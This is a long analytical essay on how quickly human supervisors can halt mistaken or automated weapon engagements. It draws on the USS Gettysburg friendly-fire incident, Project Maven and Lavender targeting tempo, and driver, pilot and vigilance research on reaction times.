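The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, so this was a human-in-the-loop engagement. The crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles.

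USS Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working at the time, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) adds that a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so when two more tracks approached, the system labelled them "unknown".

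The crew also had little practice with the carrier. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and an oiler shortage had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser had no part in planning that night's strikes.

The investigators nonetheless judged the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). The captain therefore had reason to stop before firing the first missile. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also blamed the crew's overreliance on information from the ship's systems. This is a form of automation bias, even though a person fired the weapon.

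#### The view from the two jets

The two trained crew members of the first Super Hornet had an unobstructed view of the missile as it left the ship, and thought it had been fired at a Houthi drone they had been looking for themselves. They recognised it as a threat only when it reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected just before it struck.

The second jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw the cruiser launch another missile and watched it correct its course towards them. Because they had seen the aircraft ahead get hit, they suspected sooner than its crew had that they were the target. The pilot lit the afterburners and told his weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting.

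These two reactions fit the driving experiments, in which people responded faster the second time. On the ship, the first explosion evidently didn't change anyone's mind before the second launch.

#### The officer who gave no order

According to the investigators, the battle watch captain "did not negate an engagement" or direct anyone to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the engagement was first reported at 23:25. This officer was probably aboard the Truman rather than at the Gettysburg's firing controls, and would have had to send any order to the cruiser by radio or data link. Air Force Times doesn't state where the officer sat, but it places the finding in its account of how the strike group staff learned of the mistake, and in the US Navy a battle watch captain normally runs the watch for an admiral's staff.

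The published extracts show only that this officer's part of the halt took almost five minutes or longer, counted from a direct warning, and none of that time was spent pressing a button. The five minutes are a lower limit rather than a measured halt time, because the extracts don't make clear whether an order finally came or which order it was.

Other people called for a cease-fire, but TWZ reports that their calls were "ignored or unheard". These callers had noticed the error and decided to stop the firing, and the halt failed while they were passing the order. The Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", can alert everyone on the circuit in about a second. According to Air Force Times, commanders saw the disaster coming too late for the call to avert it.

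#### Whether anyone could have stopped the second missile

The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to stop the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also concluded that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but didn't challenge the decision forcefully enough.

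That conclusion is easy to accept for the first shot, because the contrary evidence had built up before the captain fired. There was much less time to prevent the second, because the launches fell within two consecutive clock minutes and so were less than two minutes apart. Anyone who realised the mistake only when the first missile exploded had even less time, since the second jet's crew saw that explosion before they saw the second missile leave. In that time, somebody on the carrier would have had to believe the warning, tell the admiral or act without him, reach the cruiser and persuade its captain. A standing rule that any "stop shooting" call suspends all launches would have removed the middle steps.

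Once the second missile was in the air, only a hold fire could have helped the jet, and only if the ship was able to destroy the missile in flight. No published account describes an attempt. The missile most likely missed, although The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that someone stopped it. The aircrew testified that they saw its motor burn out, felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, and saw it hit the water. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this agrees with the miss distance of 100 feet in The Aviationist.

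The silence could have affected a third friendly aircraft, which the Gettysburg was also tracking. The crew didn't fire at it, and the accounts of the investigation don't explain why.

The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives, a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships. Better identification should reduce wrong engagements, but it won't shorten the time it takes for an order from a carrier to reach a cruiser that has already begun to fire.

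### Machines that kept going

In two other cases the people nearby had no doubt that something was wrong, but the machine didn't stop in time.

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its intended line of fire and fired on the soldiers beside it. Nine died and more than a dozen were injured. Early press reports blamed the gun's computer and said an officer ran forward to switch it off but couldn't. The defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the gun was under computer control when it turned, and they include no reliable second-by-second log.

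The time available to halt the gun can be estimated from its rate of fire and the speed of its shells. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the two together fire about 18 a second. The gun would fire about ten rounds in the 0.56 seconds that police officers needed to spot a pattern and begin to pull a trigger. The shells leave the barrels at more than 1,000 metres per second and cross 100 metres in under a tenth of a second, so nobody standing in line with the gun could have reacted to the first rounds. A halt could only have shortened the burst. If the reports about the officer are right, the officer had completed every human step in halting the gun, but the control didn't work.

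The other case happened during a US Navy test at sea, not an attack. An uncrewed boat escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain. The source is one sentence in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion essay arguing for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It gives no speed or distance, and doesn't make clear who had a stop control or whether someone used it to end the three minutes. At 20 knots, for example, a boat covers almost two kilometres in three minutes.

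The incident bears on how designers should account for machine delay, though it is weak evidence about how fast people react. A delay measured on a working link, say half a second, describes the normal case. If the link or the control software fails one time in a thousand, the slowest halts will consist almost entirely of machine delay, and training the operator won't shorten them.

### Two airliners

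On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave permission to fire while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy's investigation found that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between his learning that the aircraft was a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time sailors told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing.

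On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq hours before and expected a response. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh was responsible for the unit, so he had an interest in making the time sound short. Even if the operator had only ten seconds before firing the first missile, he had about 30 more before firing the second.

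In both cases the airliner would have been safe if the person had done nothing, so neither was a failed veto. Both cases still weaken the idea that a longer window is enough by itself. The captain of the Vincennes had almost four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but the reports reaching him were wrong, and further reports reinforced the mistake.

### Why successful halts go missing

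A board of inquiry meets when an aircraft is lost or somebody dies. If a supervisor stops a wrong engagement in time, no board meets, and the only trace may be a log entry or an anecdote. Accident records therefore overrepresent engagements in which nobody intervened or the halt came too late, and they include very few successful halts.

Suppose an automatic battery starts 50 wrong engagements over several years, each with a 15-second veto window. Its operators stop 45 of them, after 8 seconds on average, and fail to stop the other five, so the true failure rate is 10%. If only the five failures are investigated, someone who reads the inquiries will find a failure rate of 100% and won't learn about the 8-second average. The inquiries can establish only that the operators didn't halt those five engagements within 15 seconds, not whether they would have pressed the button after 16 seconds or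 never.

The records can also overstate how well operators perform. If a munition destroys a civilian van and the unit reports an enemy vehicle, no one records that the operator failed to veto the strike. Aircraft are easier to trace than vans because people notice when one fails to land, which is one reason so many of the known cases involve pilots.

Because the number of Patriot launches in the 2003 invasion is known, the rate of friendly hits can be calculated. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, this figure is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 50%. It also excludes any misidentified tracks on which crews held fire.

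Such cases probably exist. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls from the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot's automatic mode misclassified or misidentified aircraft but no harm resulted. Some of these may have been successful vetoes. The reports as he describes them don't show who stopped which engagement, or how quickly.

Near misses also stay out of public view for a long time. US Central Command's first statement on the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that the ship shot down, according to Task & Purpose. The public had no official account of the missile that passed 100 feet from a second crew, or of the tracking of a third aircraft, until the Navy released its investigation. If the first missile had also missed, there might have been a much smaller inquiry, or no public one.

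A mistaken engagement can also end harmlessly without anyone intervening. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that the drone survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned and the missiles never reached it. The incident is therefore not evidence of how fast a crew can halt an engagement.

One well-known case comes close to a documented halt. In April 1982, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward was commanding a British naval force sailing towards the Falkland Islands and had permission to shoot down an Argentine Boeing 707 that had been following his ships. Radar operators picked up what seemed to be the same aircraft, and the force prepared to fire. Woodward asked whether the track matched a civil air route. It lay on a line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro, so he called off the engagement. The aircraft was a Brazilian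 airliner. Woodward described the incident in his memoir, *One Hundred Days*, but no board reconstructed it.

The airliner was saved by comparing its track with the civil air routes, the same check the operator makes in the earlier invented example. But Woodward was in the loop and stopped an attack before anyone had launched. He also had the authority to decide, so he didn't need to report to anyone and wait for an answer. A junior operator supervising a battery in automatic mode would have had to finish the same check before the system fired.

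The third aircraft near the Gettysburg is the other possible case of a halted engagement. The ship's crew may have recognised it, heard one of the calls to cease fire, or not reached the point of firing. If somebody stopped that engagement, the unredacted report may contain the most useful halt time of the night.

Armed forces could collect such times without waiting for an accident. They could log every "engage hold" on an automatic battery and every withdrawn permission to fire, recording when the track appeared and when the command took effect. Aviation authorities already gather reports of near misses between aircraft for the same reason. Crews would need some protection from punishment, because an operator who mistakenly stops an engagement against a real missile has little reason to report it.

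## The pace at which trained units make engagement decisions

Armed forces rarely publish how long it takes to stop an engagement, but they often publish how quickly they can start one. Those figures describe tempo, the rate at which a unit makes and carries out engagement decisions. They are relevant to a veto because firing and halting both require a crew to notice a target, judge it and pass orders. Some figures come from combat and others from exercises, but one of the best known is a goal that later writers have reported as an actual result.

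### Ship crews in the Red Sea

The destroyer USS Carney came home in May 2024 after almost eight months of shooting down Houthi drones and missiles. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that engaging an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to detect the missile, decide whether it was coming towards them and within range of their weapons, and check that nobody was out on deck.

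This figure is a captain's spoken estimate rather than a logged time, and he didn't define when the interval started or ended. It may also reflect how much time the crew had more than how much they needed. A crew that has nine seconds must decide within nine seconds or fail, and the Carney's crew succeeded, so their decision time had to fit within the time available.

The questions in Robertson's account are about geometry. Few friendly aircraft could be confused with a ballistic missile, so the crew could skip most of the identification, the step the Gettysburg's crew got wrong. Nine to 20 seconds is therefore a reasonable figure for a practised crew that has little doubt about what it is looking at. A crew that has to find out whether a track is friendly will usually need longer.

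The ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in about seven months, or roughly once every four days. But it faced 19 threats on 19 October alone, so the average rate is a poor guide to a crew's workload during a heavy attack.

### Minutes and seconds in US Army exercises

The US Army measures "sensor-to-shooter" time, which runs from the detection of a target to when a weapon crew can fire at it or has fired. Developers in Project Convergence, a series of technology trials that began in 2020, told Fox News that they had cut this time from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases". This compares the worst case before the change with the best case after it.

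At the 2024 trials, some steps that had taken minutes took seconds, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, partly credited simpler procedures. Soldiers stopped over-classifying information, so they could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person. That person's job was probably to protect classified information, not to judge targets, but anyone who reads target data before it reaches a gun has a chance to question it.

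The largest reduction comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open on satellite images, and the system passed its position to a Marine missile unit. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By 2024 it took less than one minute. These figures measure how long it took to pass data about a target, and may include little or no time for a person's review.

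Much of the time saved involved no judgment. Defense One (2023) reports that approval from the defense secretary or the president could take days or weeks, partly because staff had to print material in secure locations and build slide presentations. Drew Cukor, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Taken literally, those figures mean that software that gathered all the data instantly would make the job about 33 times faster, and any further gain would have to come from shortening the analysis.

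### A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, and the war in Iran

Project Maven's main product is the Maven Smart System, software that gathers satellite, drone and radar data, marks possible targets and carries strike requests through the chain of command. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that about 20 people using it in Scarlet Dragon matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders also hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one.

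Later articles have stated this hope with more certainty. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* states that the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, though software nominating a target is not the same as a person making a decision. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts the goal into one decision every 3.6 seconds and suggests that the head of US Central Command has confirmed it. His remarks were about AI speeding up slow processes in general and did not confirm any hourly rate.

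Combat figures from the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cover targets struck, not proposals reviewed. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. For comparison, Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, cites Israeli military claims of 11,000 targets in the first 23 days in Gaza and 1,600 in one day in Lebanon in September 2024.

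| Figure | What it counts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | US Army goal for decisions | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,600 in a day, Lebanon | Targets struck | 54 seconds |
| 1,000 in a day, Iran | Targets struck | 86 seconds |
| 11,000 in 23 days, Gaza | Targets struck | 3.0 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days, Iran | Targets struck | 4.2 minutes |

The interval equals the time for each decision only if one person makes all the decisions, one after another. If 20 people work separately, each can spend 20 times as long on each one. The goal of 1,000 an hour would then allow 72 seconds for each decision, and the first day in Iran would have allowed almost 29 minutes for each target.

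Even a slow review would have been feasible that day. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. The number of strikes therefore isn't enough to determine whether officers rushed their approvals. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds the software, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

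CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSIS gives figures for the speed but no error rate to support the claim about quality.

### Drones and air defence in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera video for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 items a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People still check the targets and decide which to attack with scarce ammunition. At that rate, one analyst working around the clock could give each item about 50 seconds, while 30 analysts on eight-hour shifts, ten at a time, could give each more than eight minutes.

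The same piece describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone whose operators don't approve each attack on an incoming drone. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules. A supervisor could then veto an attack only if the interceptor accepts commands in flight.

The Cipher Brief says that cheap drones and AI have cut sensor-to-shooter times for ground attacks from days to minutes. Defense One reported that by early 2024 some Russian artillery crews could target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it, with the help of reconnaissance drones but without an advanced network. These times include steps such as sending coordinates and aiming the gun, so the decision itself took less time.

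### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling "dozens of them every day", according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. The officer said they added only a stamp of approval. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the check was only to confirm that the marked person was male.

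*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong. If that is right, the content of the check matters more than its length. A check that only confirms the target is male cannot catch a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter, whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

The officer's numbers also make it doubtful that reviews were short for lack of time. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes of a working day. The officer may have had other duties, but on this account the main reason seems to be that the army didn't require more. An intelligence source had earlier told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Feasibility depends on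 how long each review takes. Reviewing 37,000 people for ten minutes each would occupy 26 analysts for 30 eight-hour days, while two hours each would occupy more than 300 for the same period.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, replied that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The reply contradicts the officer's account of the practice but gives no alternative figure for the time analysts spend on each target.

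An Israeli military source gave a fuller reply in 2026, after the documentary *Naza* repeated many of the allegations. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, the source said that a strike passes through intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a final check of real-time information, and that the film's witnesses usually describe only the first stage. This is the army's best answer, because 20 seconds at one stage can be part of a review that takes hours. Its strength depends on whether anyone at a later stage checks again that the person is a fighter. The source says that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, but does not say how long they spend on it.

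*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in 2024 by RUSI, a London defence institute, pointed out that outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure therefore still rests on one person's testimony. Doubts about the data are better supported. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same data that produced it will tend to agree with it.

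In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, explain that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and that users can choose the score above which someone becomes a target. The Israeli army disputes this last point. But if there is such a threshold, lowering it increases the reviewers' workload.

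### From workload to delay

An operator's load is the number of proposals an hour multiplied by the seconds each review takes, divided by 3,600. At 20 seconds a review, 60 proposals an hour fill a third of the operator's time, and 180 fill all of it.

Delays start well before proposals reach 180 an hour, the most an operator can handle at 20 seconds each. If 60 proposals arrive exactly a minute apart, none waits. If they arrive three at a time, every three minutes, the first in each group waits 0 seconds, the second 20 and the third 40. The average wait is then 20 seconds, although the operator is still free for two-thirds of the hour.

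For proposals that arrive at random and independently of one another, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as

*wait* = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *s* is the length of a review, the same for every proposal, and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that reviews fill. As *ρ* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. In the table, *s* is 20 seconds and the operator takes the proposals in order. The last column is for a weapon under management by exception, with a countdown of 30 seconds from each proposal.

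| Proposals an hour | Time filled | Average wait | Wait plus review | Attacks that start before their review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 5 s | 25 s | 21% |
| 90 | 50% | 10 s | 30 s | 36% |
| 120 | 67% | 20 s | 40 s | 53% |
| 150 | 83% | 50 s | 70 s | 75% |
| 162 | 90% | 90 s | 110 s | 84% |

At 60 proposals an hour, one attack in five begins before the operator has finished checking it, even though the operator looks underused and the average answer comes 5 seconds before the deadline. Real threats tend to arrive in waves, as the Carney's 19 did, which makes the delays worse than if they arrived at random.

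A unit can answer proposals faster by adding people or shortening the review. If two operators split 120 proposals at random, each has the load in the first row. At 150 proposals an hour, cutting the review from 20 seconds to 10 reduces the average time to an answer from 70 seconds to about 14. A busy unit will always be tempted to shorten the review, because doing so has no immediate drawback and improves every figure that a commander is likely to see. The errors that the shorter review misses appear only later, and some may never be found.

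### What practice changes

Practice almost certainly makes crews faster, but we can't determine by how much from the tempo figures, because the software improved along with the soldiers. The XVIII Airborne Corps went through at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon, and its developers updated the software every 90 days in step with the exercises. To separate the two effects, the Army would have to give the same version of the software to a practised cell and a new one.

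As far as Robertson's account goes, the Carney's crew had the same system throughout. He says most of their anxiety came after the first engagement, before they knew the pattern of the attacks. Later they found some targets predictable enough to engage with the ship's five-inch gun, which saved missiles. This suggests that the crew learned what Houthi attacks look like. Such knowledge speeds up correct decisions, but it could also lead a crew to mistake a friendly aircraft for an attack if it arrives at the time and from the direction that attacks usually do.

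Units perform worse when their members lack practice. Inexperienced sailors and system breakdowns hinder the work of warships' combat information centres even in peaceful waters, according to The War Zone's *Red Sea attacks are testing combat information centers aboard U.S. Navy warships*. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli army brought reservists who had never served in intelligence into its targeting directorate, according to a veteran's account to Haaretz cited in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Someone who has never built a case against a target is likely to struggle to see what is missing from one.

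None of this shows that practised crews halt more wrong engagements. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had practised engaging early and trusting the system. Pilots train a great deal and still follow bad automated advice. The best reading is that crews get better at whatever their exercises reward. Scarlet Dragon's main results are times and staff numbers, which reward fast approval.

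A crew that works faster can also approve more wrong attacks per hour, even if it is just as careful. Suppose one in ten proposed attacks is wrong. A new crew reviews 120 proposals an hour and catches 60% of the 12 wrong ones, so it approves about 5. After training, it reviews 240 an hour and still catches 60% of the wrong ones, but there are now 24, so it approves about 10. To keep the number at 5, the trained crew would have to catch 80%. An exercise could measure this by planting wrong targets among the right ones, as simulator researchers do, and reporting both the share the crew stopped and the time it took.

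### Whether speed is worth the cost

The argument that speed is a military necessity starts from the risk that an opponent will decide faster. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the whole decision cycle runs at human speed while a person makes the decision. If an enemy lets machines decide, the piece says, its cycle will be orders of magnitude faster, and human review becomes "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The piece limits the argument to certain kinds of decision and makes it first for cyber defence, where a mistake compromises a network rather than destroying a building.

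It also discusses what the reviewer of an AI-generated target list does, since repeating the machine's work uses up the time the machine saved. The reviewer can instead check only the one thing the machine is likely to get wrong, such as whether a building's use has changed.

Congress heard the opposite view on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. If proposals arrive faster than anyone can verify them, an officer who approves them has no grounds for doing so.

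The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions", which can be true however quickly they make them. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but puts no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the present approach to sprinting with scissors.

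The two sides often have different targets in mind. The argument from necessity is strong for the Carney, which had 20 seconds at most, and for an Octopus interceptor facing dozens of drones, but it is much weaker for a building. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, the Arms Control Association reports. The building had once been part of a military complex, according to media accounts that Al-Monitor cites. Nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed to the error. But a school doesn't move, and if the planners' information was out of date, another hour spent on recent images might have revealed that with little military disadvantage.

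## Why live response times differ from laboratory times

To measure fairly how much slower people respond in live conditions, researchers have to time the same response twice, either with and without warning or in a simulator and in real life. They have done this mainly with drivers and pilots. The following two times can't show how much slower people are in live engagements, because the tasks have little in common. Police officers in a laboratory stopped pulling a trigger about a third of a second after a light went off, while an officer on watch during the Gettysburg incident gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

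### Braking with and without warning

In 2000 the psychologist Marc Green reviewed many data sets on how quickly drivers brake. He concluded that whether the driver expected to brake mattered most, and that age, sex, mental workload and urgency had smaller effects.

| Situation | Typical time to brake | Compared with an expected signal |
|---|---|---|
| The driver knows when and where the signal will come | 0.70 to 0.75 s | 1 |
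| The car ahead shows its brake lights | 1.25 s | 1.7 times |
| Something suddenly moves into the driver's path | 1.5 s | 2.1 times |

A reply in the same journal agreed with Green that no single braking time fits every situation, but argued that his three values took too little account of urgency. On real roads, unwarned drivers who were about four seconds from hitting an obstacle braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, depending on the site. Based on those times, surprised drivers take 1.4 to 1.8 times as long to brake as forewarned ones, rather than twice as long.

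Road engineers' measurements are a better match for an operator's live response than laboratory times are. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which combines four coordinated braking studies, reports that drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object. One driver in twenty took longer than 2.0 seconds.

Both sides of the dispute accept that surprise slows people down. Many older figures don't include this delay because, as Triggs and Harris pointed out in *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli*, most studies of drivers' reaction times used participants who had been briefed.

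The ratio is hard to apply to a weapon. Surprise added between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds to braking. A crew that needs 12 seconds for an expected halt would need less than 13 for an unexpected one if surprise adds a similar amount to every response, but 24 if it doubles every response. Braking involves very little diagnosis, so braking times can't show which estimate is closer.

### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

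Pilots' emergencies involve more diagnosis. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three events they practise in training: a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these events both in their familiar form and unexpectedly. When surprised, they responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. The same review describes a 1999 experiment by Beringer and Howard on malfunctioning automation, which is closer to a supervisor's problem. Those pilots also reacted slowly, and some of their actions were unhelpful.

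Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once expecting the stall and once not. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a surprised pilot first has to make sense of what is happening, and that skills practised only in predictable, scripted scenarios may fail in an emergency. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task ahead and having to change it quickly.

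Surprise can slow a veto by more than a fraction of a second because a supervisor who believes that a missile is approaching has to give up that belief before the trained response can help. Surprise therefore raises the average response time mainly by lengthening recognition. It also raises the chance of no response, because some people will keep interpreting new evidence to fit the old belief until it is too late to halt the engagement.

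Surprise differs from startle, the reflex that follows a loud bang or a violent jolt. Either or both could explain the results of Casner and his colleagues, according to the review. A supervisor whose weapon picks the wrong target may be surprised without being startled, because the screen looks the same as in a correct engagement. Without the jolt, the supervisor has one less cue that something has gone wrong.

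Landman cautioned that the best way to train pilots for surprise is still unclear. Crews who practise vetoes only in exercises announced as veto practice should not expect the same response times on an ordinary watch.

### Drivers who were faster on the road

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulated and live responses. Twenty-six people drove an automated car in a simulator, and twelve others drove a Tesla on British motorways with Autopilot engaged. In both settings, a recorded voice asked drivers to "please resume control", which they were to do only when they felt it was safe.

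| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The motorway drivers took about two-thirds as long as the simulator drivers to take back control. They were also about a second faster at handing control to the car. Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the difference to being on a real road, where drivers felt more at risk.

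The groups differed in other ways. People in the simulator had to press a button on a touch screen, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training, which the insurer required, and had used driver-assistance systems before. Any of these differences could account for part of the 1.5 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues reply that earlier studies found effects of a similar size. But without a simulator that has the Tesla's controls, nobody can say how much of the gain came from driving on a real road.

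The study also reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times and treats it as strong support for simulators. However, the researchers sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before calculating the correlation. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, so the result shows that the times were spread out in a similar way, not that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

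Neither group was surprised by the requests, which came every 30 to 45 seconds. The study therefore compares live with simulated responses but leaves out surprise, the factor that Green found most important. Together, the two sets of results suggest that real danger doesn't by itself slow people down, and that it may make them faster when they know what the signal is and how to respond.

According to Google figures reported by Eriksson and colleagues, the company's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond across 272 failures of a prototype's automation on public roads. That is well below the typical takeover time in simulators. Their job was to watch for failures, and a real car also gives cues that a fixed simulator can't, such as a lurch or a drift felt through the seat. A weapon's supervisor usually has only the cues that the designers put on the screen.

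Whether arousal helps also depends on the control. Strong arousal speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones, according to Green's website, Visual Expert. A frightened operator may therefore hit a large stop button faster than a calm operator would, but fumble a command that takes three taps in a menu.

### Rare events and long watches

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could watch a screen before they began to miss things. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes how participants in his experiment watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in twenty minutes the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Some watched for two hours without a break.

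Participants missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low, a pattern psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. A half-hour break fully restored their performance.

Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. In one, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it worsened their performance overall, but they improved sharply when it came. In the other, participants were told to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone. This had no effect. The interruption may therefore have helped more than the encouragement did.

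The size of the decline varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where participants watched for about 30 signals an hour. At the start, the groups detected between 67% and 85% of the signals. By the end of watches of up to two hours, two groups detected only slightly more than half, but the third still detected about 75%. People also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, participants took longer to respond to flashes of light and missed more skips of a clock as the watch went on. Thirty-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

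Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about why watchers' performance declines over time. Watchers might become worse at telling signals from non-signals, demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop paying attention for a while. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested all three explanations in a preregistered replication. Stricter standards and lapses of attention accounted for most of the decline.

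For a veto, a lapse in attention is worse than a slow response. If the window for halting an engagement is 15 seconds and an operator normally needs 8, a tired operator who needs 10 can still halt it. An operator who stops paying attention for 20 seconds may miss the whole window. Long watches therefore add little to the average response time but greatly increase the chance of no response.

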